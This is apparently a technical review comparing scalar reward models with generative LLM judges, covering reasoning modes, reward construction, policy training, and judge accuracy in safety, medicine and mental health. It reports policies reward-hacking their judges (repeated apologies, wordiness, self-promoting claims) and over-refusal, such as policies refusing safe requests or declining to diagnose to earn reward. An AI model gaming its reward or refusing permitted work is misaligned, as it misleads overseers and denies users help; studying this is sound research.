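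Con-J did better than the scalar model when both had learned from biased data. To see whether the written reasons helped, Ye and colleagues trained another version that gave only a verdict. On the reversed pairs, this version was much less accurate than the full Con-J when more than 20% of the training data had the format pattern, or more than 33% had the length pattern. On ordinary pairs, the two versions were about equally accurate. Ye and colleagues suggest that mathematical solutions already contain their working, so the judge gained little by writing out its own reasons.

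Con-J's reasons did not always support its verdicts. As training continued, GPT-4o rated the reasons as more correct but less consistent with the verdicts. One question was about soldiers who had to build a 2,000-metre line and had averaged 350 metres a day for three days. One solution correctly found 950 metres left, and the other found 1,400. Con-J chose the correct solution, but its critique described the wrong one as accurate and did not mention the subtraction error.

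### One model, with and without reasoning

Ye and colleagues limited the judgements in Con-J's training data to 512 tokens, whereas newer judges often reason for thousands. To measure what this longer reasoning adds, Wu and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to judge in two modes. In fast mode, it reads both responses and immediately answers "A" or "B". In slow mode, it reasons first. They trained the fast mode on 20,000 preference pairs, then the slow mode with outcome-only reinforcement learning.

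| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast mode | 87.5% | 80.3% | 65.1% |
| Slow mode | 91.9% | 88.2% | 72.4% |
| Slow mode only when unsure | 92.0% | 87.9% | 73.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, scalar, same size | 93.7% | 82.6% | 73.4% |

The fast mode reads the two responses together and answers with a token, so it is not a true scalar reward model. Comparing it with the slow mode shows the effect of reasoning, not of replacing the output layer. The slow mode had also benefited from two stages of training. When the team trained one model only to answer immediately and another only to reason, reasoning made almost no difference on RewardBench (87.6% against 87.8%). The reasoning model still led by 3.3 points on RM-Bench and 6.3 on JudgeBench.

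The gains from reasoning in the full model depended heavily on the subject.

| Test and subject | Fast mode | Slow mode |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, chat | 82.7% | 83.9% |
| RM-Bench, safety | 93.1% | 94.5% |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 75.7% | 89.4% |
| RM-Bench, code | 64.9% | 75.8% |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | 62.6% | 61.9% |
| JudgeBench, reasoning | 58.6% | 77.6% |
| JudgeBench, mathematics | 78.4% | 82.1% |
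| JudgeBench, coding | 67.9% | 81.0% |

Reasoning helped most when the judge could work out the answer. It did not help with knowledge questions, probably because a model can't deduce a fact it never learned. In a smaller, 4-billion-parameter model, reasoning lowered accuracy on these questions from 63.6% to 58.0%.

Con-J showed nearly the opposite pattern, with a clear lead in text creation and almost none in mathematics or code. Its critiques may have been too short to recheck a calculation or trace a program. The two studies also used different baselines, since Ye and colleagues compared Con-J with a true scalar model.

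The heavily trained Skywork model, also built on Qwen3, leads the slow mode by 1.8 points on RewardBench and by 1 point on JudgeBench, a gap of only three or four pairs. It trails by 5.6 points on RM-Bench. Its RewardBench lead may partly reflect a flaw in the benchmark. Wu and colleagues note that the correct mathematical solutions in RewardBench often put the final answer in a box while the wrong ones use a different format, so a model can learn to recognise the format.

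With enough preference data, a scalar model can roughly match a reasoning judge of the same size on two of the three tests. The judge needed far fewer preference pairs, but it was built on Qwen3, which had already learned to reason before Wu and colleagues began training it.

### When to reason

Wu and colleagues' third version starts in fast mode and reasons only when two measures of confidence are both low. The first is the gap between the probabilities of the two possible verdicts:

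C₁ = |P(A) − P(B)|.

The second looks at the 20 likeliest tokens other than "A" and "B":

C₂ = −(1/20) · Σ log P(token).

C₂ falls when these irrelevant tokens become more probable, which suggests that the model is unsure what to write. The thresholds are the averages of C₁ and C₂ on training pairs that the model judged correctly, about 0.64 and 15.1. If the model gives A a probability of 0.97 and B 0.02, the gap (C₁) is 0.95 and the fast verdict stands. If the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.38, the gap is 0.22, and the model reasons if C₂ is also below its threshold.

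The model kept its fast verdict in 39% of cases, and 96% of those verdicts were right. This reduced token use by an average of 22.5% across the three tests, with almost no loss of accuracy. The reduction was 39.1% on RewardBench but only 6.2% on JudgeBench, where the model was rarely confident enough to keep its fast verdict. *Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement between answers instead of token probabilities. Its model gives several quick answers and reasons at length only if fewer than 80% of them agree. About 58% of the paper's benchmark cases did not need the longer reasoning.

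Reasoning can also make a correct verdict wrong. On JudgeBench, it corrected 180 of the fast verdicts but reversed 127 that had been right. Wu and colleagues calculate that a perfect method of choosing between the two modes would reach 90.3% accuracy, while theirs reached 73.0%. Much of that difference may be unattainable. If two judges guessed independently between two answers, at least one would be right 75% of the time, but nobody could tell which.

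### Easy and hard comparisons

Wu and colleagues compared different open models on RM-Bench and found that scalar models lead on easy comparisons and trail on hard ones. A comparison is easy when the more elaborate response is correct and hard when it is wrong.

INF-ORM, a scalar model with 70 billion parameters, is right on 91.8% of easy comparisons and 44.8% of hard ones. A generative judge with 14 billion parameters, from the RM-R1 family, is right on 89.5% of the easy ones and 76.7% of the hard ones.

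But these models also differ in their training data and base models. When Wu and colleagues held the base model fixed, reasoning raised accuracy from 79.4% to 89.5% on easy comparisons and from 81.5% to 87.4% on hard ones. The fast mode, which answered without reasoning, still showed no sign of favouring elaborate responses.

The LatentRM experiments are a better test because they include a true scalar model with the same base model as the generative judge. After training, the judge led by 14.3 points on hard comparisons. If the overall RM-Bench score is the average of the three difficulty levels, as it is in Wu and colleagues' results, the judge led by only about 1 point on the other two levels combined. The judge's advantage on hard comparisons therefore holds in a controlled test, but the scalar models' advantage on easy ones has appeared only between models that also differ in other ways.

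### Turning verdicts into rewards

A judge can be right about which response is better and still give a policy a poor training signal. Group-based reinforcement learning compares each reward with the group average, and it also divides the difference by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

A scalar model supplies the rewards directly. With a pairwise judge, developers often use a method like GRAM's, in which the reward is the probability that a response beats a reference response.

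Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, found that this works badly when the judge reasons first. The reasoning usually determines the verdict before the judge states it, so the probability is close to 0 or 1. In a related judge that they trained to rate single responses, 42.3% of the probabilities were below 0.1 and 46.0% were above 0.9, so most good responses had similar probabilities.

The small differences that remain can distort training. Suppose four responses have probabilities of 0.990, 0.992, 0.994 and 0.996 of beating the reference. These differences may be noise, but subtracting the mean and dividing by the tiny standard deviation produces advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training would then update the model as strongly as if the four responses clearly differed in quality.

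RRC, which stands for Ranking-based Reward Construction, ignores the probabilities and counts wins. In its anchor version, a fixed model writes eight reference responses to each prompt before training begins. The judge compares each new response with all eight, and

reward = 0.1 × number of anchors beaten.

A response that beats seven anchors gets 0.7 and one that beats five gets 0.5, although both might have beaten a single reference. Because the anchors do not change, the standard stays the same as the policy improves. However, a policy good enough to beat every anchor would learn nothing more from the comparisons.

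The other version compares the policy's responses with one another and counts each one's wins within the group. This can produce circular results, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. When the team uses repeated votes, it resolves them by searching for the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes.

### Policies trained on both designs

In one of the few direct tests, Wang and colleagues trained the same policy against a scalar model and a generative judge. Both reward models started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and learned from the same 40,500 preference pairs in HelpSteer3. The policy was also an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

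AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v2 measure how often a language model prefers the policy's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model. A language model also scores the policy's answers on WildBench. MMLU-Redux and MATH-500 use questions with known answers.

| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, before reinforcement learning | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
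| Scalar model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
| Judge, verdict probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| Judge, wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 46.4 |
| Judge, anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 47.8 |
| Judge, anchors with eight votes each | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 56.9 | 48.6 |

The judge was no better than the scalar model overall when verdict probabilities were the rewards, leading on two of the five tests and trailing on three. With anchors, it led on all five. Training against the scalar model also lowered the policy's MMLU-Redux score by 2.7 points, while training with anchors left it unchanged.

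Extra computation does not seem to explain the gains. In a test with 3-billion-parameter reward models, Wang and colleagues ran the judge as many times as their ranking methods did and averaged the verdict probabilities. The policy trained this way scored 30.1 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8 for the one trained with anchors. In the main experiment, training took 8.2 hours with the scalar model and 10.6 hours with anchors.

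This is good evidence for counting wins, but weaker evidence for generative judges in general. The judge had more information, because it learned from the human-written reasons in HelpSteer3 while the scalar model saw only the preference labels. The team also did not try converting the scalar model's scores into rankings, which might have helped that model too.

A later experiment by other researchers supports comparing responses rather than scoring them separately. *MatrixReward* (2026) used RRC's version without anchors as a baseline. That baseline averaged 61.8 on four tests of open-ended writing and chat, compared with 56.1 for the best method that scored each response separately against a rubric. MatrixReward's own method, which also compares responses, averaged 63.0. None of the baselines was a scalar reward model, so the experiment tests ways of using a judge and doesn't show whether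 scalar or generative models are better.

The LatentRM team found a similar result. Their policy trained with LatentRM clearly beat the one trained with the scalar model, and the one trained with the generative judge nearly matched LatentRM's. Together with RRC, this suggests that a generative judge can produce a better policy than a scalar model trained on the same labels, at least for models of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

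### Whether better judges make better policies

The Qwen team trained the same 30-billion-parameter policy with each of two generative judges and tested the results on Arena-Hard v2. One judge had been rewarded only for its verdicts, and the other also for matching human reasons.

| Policy | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.6% | 41.1% |
| Trained with the outcome-only judge | 19.1% | 62.0% |
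| Trained with the judge rewarded for reasons | 21.2% | 69.1% |

The 7-point difference in creative writing is well outside the margins of error, which are about 2 points either way, but the difference on hard prompts is not. Training with either judge produced most of the improvement over the starting policy, and supervising the judge's reasons added a further gain in creative writing. The Qwen team thinks this is because creative requests often contain requirements, such as word limits, that a careless judge does not check. Outcome-only training had also damaged the judge's reasons most in creative writing.

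More accurate judges do not always produce better policies. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained two generative judges to mark each step of a mathematical solution as correct or incorrect. Only one of them explained every mark. The judge without explanations was slightly better at finding the first wrong step, with a score of 67.5 against 65.7. But the policy trained with the explaining judge averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, against 44.1% for the other policy. The explaining judge's policy scored higher on all six, although on two of them the difference was a single problem out of 30.

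*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a study with the opposite result. Judges that reasoned before answering were consistently more accurate on held-out tests than judges that answered at once, but their advantage shrank during policy training and often reversed. Written reasoning thus helped the policy in one study despite lower test accuracy, and could hurt it in another despite higher accuracy. Developers can't rely on test accuracy alone to predict which judge will train the better policy.

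A reward model can do well on accuracy tests and still train a policy badly, partly because the tests use a fixed set of responses, while a policy keeps producing new ones. The model may judge 95% of ordinary responses correctly but give high scores to a rare kind of bad response. Such responses barely affect its test accuracy, but training rewards the policy for producing them, so they become common.

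### Reward hacking under each design

Length is the most familiar shortcut a policy can exploit in a scalar model, but others are more unusual. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy learned to exploit this and kept producing apologies until training collapsed.

A generative judge can have the same biases, as NVIDIA's wordier policies showed, and can also accept a response's claims about itself, as o3-mini did with the advertisements. In their mathematics experiments, Rahman and colleagues found forms of reward hacking specific to generative judges. They rewarded only solutions with exactly one marked answer and nothing after it, which limits what a policy can add to influence the judge.

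Rubrics and supervised reasons make some of these tricks harder, but a policy can still exploit whatever a rubric leaves out. Counting wins instead of using probabilities does not remove a judge's biases either, because if a judge is biased towards longer responses, they will still win more comparisons.

Developers can also make a scoring model more robust by training it on examples designed to fool it. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested this by training Llama policies with 3 and 8 billion parameters. When a language model compared their outputs, the policies trained with the more robust reward models beat those trained with the original ones. They also drifted less from the starting model, as one would expect if they had found fewer flaws in the reward model to exploit.

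The RRC and LatentRM experiments each trained the same policy against both a scalar model and a generative judge, but neither set shows which design is harder to exploit. Wang and colleagues saved the policy every 100 steps and kept the version that did best on 500 validation prompts. This is a sensible way to get a good policy, but if a policy improved at first and then began exploiting its reward model, the final results would not show the decline.

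NVIDIA's view that generative judges are harder to exploit is plausible but unproven without a direct test. Researchers could train the same policy against each design for a long time and regularly have people grade its responses. If the reward kept rising while the human grades levelled off or fell, the policy would be exploiting the reward model. Researchers could then compare how far each policy had moved from its starting point before this happened.

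## Evidence from safety, medicine and other high-stakes evaluation

Average accuracy counts approving a tenfold overdose as no worse an error than preferring the worse of two poems. High-stakes uses need separate counts of missed harm and false alarms. On the standard safety tests, the best scalar and generative reward models score about the same, partly because those tests mostly check whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests. In medicine and mental health, researchers have compared generative judges with clinicians and found many false alarms and some serious misses.

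### When harm is rare

Suppose a hospital's chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful. A judge that passes every answer is 99% accurate but catches none of the harmful ones. A second judge catches 80% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It flags 575 answers, 80 of them harmful, which makes it far more useful than the first judge despite its lower accuracy.

| Judge | Answers flagged | Harmful answers caught | Harmful answers missed | Accuracy |
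|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 99.00% |
| Catches 80%, 5% false alarms | 575 | 80 | 20 | 94.85% |
| Catches 95%, 5% false alarms | 590 | 95 | 5 | 95.00% |
| Catches 80%, 1% false alarms | 179 | 80 | 20 | 98.81% |

If a share p of all answers is harmful, and the judge flags a share s of the harmful answers and a share f of the safe ones, then

share of flags that are right = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p)).

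For the second judge in the table, this is 14%. Catching 95% of harmful answers instead of 80% raises it only to 16%, while cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% raises it to 45%. When harm is rare, the false-alarm rate largely determines how much work the reviewers have. But reducing false alarms doesn't help catch the 20 harmful answers that the judge missed.

Either design can produce the flags. A scalar model needs a cut-off score, which is unreliable if the model was trained only on preference pairs. A generative judge can directly label an answer safe or unsafe and give the reviewer a reason. A reviewer who is told that the dose is ten times too high knows which number to check and may settle the case in seconds, but one who is told only that the advice could be unsafe still has to read the whole answer.

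### Safety tests mainly measure refusal

*RM-Bench* covers safety and mathematics, and *RM-R1* lists the scores of 36 reward models on it. The table below shows five of them. Both 7-billion-parameter judges belong to the RM-R1 family but started from different base models.

| Reward model | Design | Safety | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (2024), 8 billion parameters | Scalar | 95.7% | 60.6% |
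| INF-ORM, 70 billion | Scalar | 94.8% | 65.6% |
| RM-R1, 32 billion, reasoning base | Generative | 95.4% | 91.8% |
| RM-R1, 7 billion, reasoning base | Generative | 85.3% | 83.9% |
| RM-R1, 7 billion, chat base | Generative | 92.6% | 67.0% |

The small scalar model and the large reasoning judge are 31 points apart in mathematics but effectively tied on safety, where the 0.3-point gap is about one item in 441. Among the 7-billion-parameter judges, the one built on a reasoning model did much better in mathematics but worse on safety.

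Much of that safety gap existed before either model was trained as a judge. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, tested the same two base models and found that the reasoning model scored 78.3% on RM-Bench's safety items and the chat model 85.1%. Practice in reasoning evidently does not teach a judge what to refuse. When they trained a judge from the reasoning model on mathematics alone, its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 86.6% to 96.4% in mathematics but fell from 71.9% to 68.9% on safety. Training on safety examples raised the safety figure to 82.2%.

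Su and colleagues' final judge, which has 7 billion parameters, scored 96.75% on RM-Bench's safety items, higher than every scalar model listed in *RM-R1*. This lead means little because the two papers report safety scores for the same RM-R1 judge that differ by more than a percentage point.

The safety items help explain why so many models score above 90%. Liu and colleagues built 157 of them from harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The right response answers the question and the wrong one refuses. The other 284 use harmful requests, such as how to make a bomb, where the right response refuses and the wrong one complies. GPT-4o wrote these refusals and an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answers, so a reward model's scores might also reflect differences in how the two models write.

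Every item is therefore a choice between answering and refusing. No item compares two helpful answers where one contains a dangerous mistake, such as a wrong dose, or two pieces of advice where one is cruel, as in the case of the discouraged worker. A high score shows that a model can recognise a request it should refuse, but is weak evidence that it can detect subtler harm.

An average can also hide a weakness in how a model judges refusals. In the RewardBench results of Lambert and colleagues, one 8-billion-parameter model had an overall safety score of 89.7%. It chose correctly on about 96% of the items from XSTest, a set of harmful requests and harmless lookalikes, but on only 62.5% of the questions from another collection, Do Not Answer.

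RMB's harmlessness items, which cover 12 kinds of request, are harder, but the gap between scalar and generative models is again small. In the *RM-R1* results, the best scalar model, with 34 billion parameters, chose the safer response in 79.5% of pairs. RM-R1's best judge, with 32 billion parameters, did so in 80.9%, and GPT-4o in 81.4%. When the models had to pick the best of several responses, all three scored between 67% and 68%.

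These models differ in size and training data as well as design. The LatentRM experiments held the base model fixed and found that the plain scalar model did better on safety, while the version that takes a critique as input did better on almost everything else. Direct comparisons on refusal therefore don't clearly favor either design.

### Safety training that does not refuse everything

A policy can avoid all harmful answers by refusing every request that sounds risky. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI tried to prevent this with graded written rules. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke the company's policy into simple propositions about a response, for example that it contains a short apology, criticises the user, or complies with the request. A language model reads each proposition and the response, and the method uses the probability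 that it answers "yes". The total reward is

total reward = r(x, y) + Σ wᵢ · φᵢ(x, y),

where r is the score from a scalar reward model trained only on helpfulness, φᵢ is a probability based on the propositions, and wᵢ is its weight. The team fitted the weights so that an ideal response would outscore a flawed one. For a bomb-making request, a brief and polite refusal should beat a refusal that lectures the user, and both should beat instructions.

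The grader writes no critique, so the method is closer to a checklist than to a full written judgement. People labelled only 518 responses, which the team used to refine the wording of the questions. But the method needs a capable grader. The largest model the team tried judged 93.6% of the propositions correctly, and the smallest 43.8%.

Mu and colleagues compared the resulting policy with one trained on a scalar reward model that had also learned from human safety ratings. Researchers then assessed the responses without knowing which policy had produced each one.

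| Source of the reward | Responses with no unsafe content | Safe requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness and rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score combines the safety and helpfulness rates, a and b, as 2ab / (a + b). It weights the two equally, so the policy trained only to be helpful scores higher than the one that never produced unsafe content. A developer mainly worried about rare catastrophic answers would weight them differently. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, the policy trained with rules produced unsafe content about 4% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the policy trained on human ratings and 31% for the helpful-only policy.

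The experiment also doesn't cleanly compare rules with scalar scores. The first policy trained on the human ratings refused every safe request in the team's evaluation, because the ratings contained too few examples of bad refusals. The team fixed the data, but the original shortage may still explain some of the remaining caution. And the rules supplemented a scalar model rather than replacing it. When the team added them to the reward model trained on human safety ratings, the policy's refusals of safe requests fell by 16%.

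The stronger argument for rules is that developers can edit them without collecting new labels. Some of OpenAI's annotators favoured responses that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help someone in another country. According to *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, OpenAI has used rule-based rewards since it launched GPT-4.

In *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, Zhou, Ji and colleagues addressed excessive refusal with a reward model that reads a response and writes the version people would have preferred. It learns to turn rejected responses into preferred ones and to copy preferred ones. During policy training, each token receives +1 until the policy's response first differs from the reward model's version. After that, a token receives −1 if the reward model would have written a different token at that point, and 0 otherwise.

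Zhou and colleagues trained policies on safety dialogues using this model and a standard scalar one. GPT-4 compared the policies' safety with that of the starting model, and a separate reward model scored their helpfulness. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter policies.

| Source of the reward | Safety win rate | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| None, starting model | 50% | −2.65 |
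| Scalar model | 60% | −12.23 |
| Corrected text, one total per response | 64% | −8.22 |
| Corrected text, a reward for each token | 81% | −4.03 |

The policy trained on the scalar model began giving stock refusals and became much less helpful, without becoming much safer. The corrected text helped a little when the team summed the token rewards into one number, and a great deal when each token kept its own reward. Most of the benefit therefore came from showing the policy where a response went wrong. The reward model never gives a reason, so the experiment supports detailed feedback more than explanations. Both measures of success also came from other models, whose biases may have affected the results.

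### Apologies and cheerful wording

Safe responses to dangerous requests often begin with an apology, so a judge may learn to treat the apology as a sign of safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested this on 11 generative judges. In one example, a user asks for ten tweets claiming that chemtrails are real, and the chatbot writes them. The researchers made a second version in which the chatbot first apologises and says it can't respond, then gives the same tweets. The two versions are equally safe, so a good judge should call a tie.

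Most judges did not. The score below is the percentage of comparisons the apologetic version won minus the percentage it lost, so a score of 0 means no bias.

| Judge | Preference for the apology |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 |
| GPT-4o | +83 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 |
| Command R Plus | −2 |
| Command R | −49 |

The effect was much smaller in a more realistic test, in which the two responses came from different models and the researchers added the apology to all of one model's responses. The apology changed that model's win rate by at most 15 points. It has the most influence when the two responses are otherwise similar, as the labels did in Tapwal and colleagues' test with near-identical summaries. In the realistic test, the order of the responses had a larger effect, changing win rates by up to 29 points.

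When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant lengthened responses without changing their meaning, win rates moved by no more than about 2 points. Several judges marked responses down for invented citations. Neither larger models nor the judges that agreed most with people were reliably more robust. Using a panel of judges reduced the problem but did not remove it. All the judges date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may do better. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites the apology result as a reason to judge mental-health conversations on defined clinical criteria instead of asking for one overall safety verdict.

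Scalar models can be swayed by tone too. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) examined a small, 435-million-parameter reward model before and after it trained on the 160,800 pairs of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Before training, harmless text lost about 0.9 points of reward; afterwards, it gained about 2.1. The model's disagreement with the human labels fell from 43% of pairs to 26%, but it got 8% of the pairs wrong after training that it had got right before. When the team rewrote responses in a more positive tone, such errors often became more likely.

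Some of the 26% are probably mistakes in the labels. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both before and after training, and on only 34% of those it got wrong both times. Revel and colleagues tested a scalar model, and Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested generative judges. The two studies used different edits and different data, so their results can't show which design is more easily affected by such edits.

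### Judges compared with physicians

OpenAI's HealthBench grades medical answers against lists of criteria, and a generative judge decides whether an answer meets each one. HealthBench compares the judge with physicians using the macro F1 score. For each kind of verdict, "met" and "not met", F1 combines the share of the judge's verdicts that are right with the share of the physicians' verdicts that it matches, and the macro score averages the two results. *LiveMedBench* (2026) uses the same measure because accuracy is misleading when most criteria have the same verdict. In the hospital example, the judge that passes everything has a macro F1 of 0.50, while the one that catches 80% of the harm with 5% false alarms has 0.61, even though its accuracy is lower.

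*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which judges agreed with human annotators on 68% to 99% of verdicts about the safety of medical answers. There is reason to be careful with these older figures, because if nearly every answer is safe in a given respect, a judge can reach 99% agreement without finding any unsafe ones.

HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, scored 0.709 for agreement with physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians score between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the topic, and that their disagreements limit how well any grader can do. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, reports a similar limit. Its physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 items. On 52 cases from the English original, its graders scored about 0.67 and the physicians 0.73. By this measure, a generative judge agrees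 with a physician about as well as another physician does, or slightly less well. But the score is an average over all criteria, from tone to emergencies, so a judge could match the physicians' average while misjudging the few criteria that matter most.

Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, examined the serious fault of giving a firm diagnosis or treatment without enough information. The judge, GPT-5.4-nano, wrote a rationale with supporting quotations for each verdict. Physicians assessed a sample of 120 of the same answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge rated 44% of them unsafe, while the physicians' majority verdict was unsafe for only 6.7%. The judge flagged every answer that the majority of physicians considered unsafe, but the majority agreed with only 15% of its flags.

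Afrasyab then assembled a sample likely to contain more unsafe answers. The judge flagged all six unsafe answers and 45% of the safe ones. With only six cases, its true detection rate could be as low as 61%.

A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, was much more lenient. Of 3,534 answers, GPT-5.4-nano alone flagged 1,147 as unsafe, and Claude alone flagged 15. Two physicians reviewed 46 of the answers that only GPT-5.4-nano had flagged and agreed with Claude every time. Afrasyab excluded a third physician's review, which consisted mostly of near-identical comments. Claude's rate of missed harm is unknown, because its part of the enriched sample contained just one unsafe answer.

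The choice of judge also changed the study's main result. Instructions to weigh the evidence before answering cut the rate of unsafe answers by 24.7 percentage points when GPT-5.4-nano was the judge and by 13.1 when Claude was. On cases with complete information, the same instructions lowered the share of correct diagnoses from 80.3% to 50.3%. A policy trained only on GPT-5.4-nano's safety verdicts could therefore earn a high reward by declining to diagnose anyone, much as OpenAI's policy learned to refuse safe requests.

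### Errors hidden in medical records

Some medical errors never appear in the answer that a judge reads. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, studied AI agents that look up patients and place orders in a simulated record system. She took 193 correct runs and made 416 copies, each with one deliberate error, such as the wrong patient or a skipped laboratory test. Six generative judges assessed both versions. Her main measure is

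Δ = P(flag | faulty run) − P(flag | correct run),

so a judge that flags everything scores 0.

Judges that saw only the agent's final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not tell faulty runs from correct ones. With the agent's actions and reasoning and the patient records, they reached 0.75 and flagged 6% of correct runs. The records made the largest difference for misreported values, since a judge can't notice a wrong number without the right one to compare it with. Also seeing the agent's reasoning made judges less likely to catch these errors, perhaps because the agent's account of the record sounded plausible.

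| Error | Average detection rate |
|---|---|
| Wrong unit | 99% |
| Wrong patient | 98% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 95% |
| Required laboratory test skipped | 95% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 93% |
| Order reported as placed but never placed | 80% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 78% |
| Laboratory value misreported | 49% |

MedGemma, a judge with special medical training, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while Gemma 3, the general model of the same size, missed none. Nine cases are few, but they are a reason not to choose a judge for its specialist training. When errors are rare, even the best judge would produce mostly false alarms. Ghafouri calculates that 25% of its warnings would be right if 1% of runs were faulty, and 63% if 5% were.

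Her study also contains some evidence of what written reasons can add. In nine of the 40 "safe" verdicts she reviewed, the judge wrote that the reported value contradicted the patient's record but still passed the run. A hospital could search the explanations for such statements and send those cases to a person. This would be only a partial safeguard, because the other 31 explanations contained no such statement.

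Ghafouri's simple program, which compared each run with fixed rules and the full patient record, caught 71% of the errors, including every skipped test but none of the wrong codes. A majority vote of the six judges caught 87%, and the program and the vote together caught 97%. Adding more judges helped less than adding the program, because the judges tended to miss the same errors. Real mistakes may be harder to find than these planted ones, because each faulty run had exactly one error and most of the correct medication orders came from a script.

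Omissions can be even harder to detect when the judge has only a finished document. Ghafouri cites *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) for the finding that judges of AI-written clinical notes detect added or altered content but do little better than chance at detecting omissions. A judge can compare a false statement with the consultation, but nothing in the note prompts it to look for a missing allergy.

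Neither Afrasyab nor Ghafouri tested a scalar model, so their error rates don't show whether a scalar model would be safer or more dangerous. *Med-RewardBench* (2025) could be used to test this. Its 1,026 expert-labelled cases combine text and medical images and suit both reward models and judges.

### Judges in mental health

In mental health, too, comparisons with clinicians have mostly tested generative judges. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tests a single judge and a panel of judges against clinicians' consensus on replies to users who show signs of psychosis. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) had GPT-4o and clinicians rate how chatbots handled conversations about suicide. They disagreed on 232 ratings. In the most common kind of disagreement, about one in five, GPT-4o's rating was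 high potential for harm and the clinician's was best practice, which are opposite ends of the scale.

*From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) traces one such error to its source. Two clinicians defined four safety checks for mental-health chatbots, including one for crisis resources such as a hotline number. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged the chatbots' replies using these rules. Of the 65 replies that already contained a crisis resource, it judged that 55 still needed one. When the researchers asked the same model only whether a resource was present, it found one in 54 of those 55.

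The model could evidently read the reply but failed to apply the rule to it. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI had likewise noticed that language models were more accurate when answering single narrow questions than when rating a response against a whole policy. The clinicians' system therefore uses the model to extract facts and a program to apply the rules, so that a reviewer can trace each verdict to a particular fact and rule. However, on the one check for which the researchers had reference answers, the Llama judge raised fewer false alarms about a crisis than the clinicians' system.
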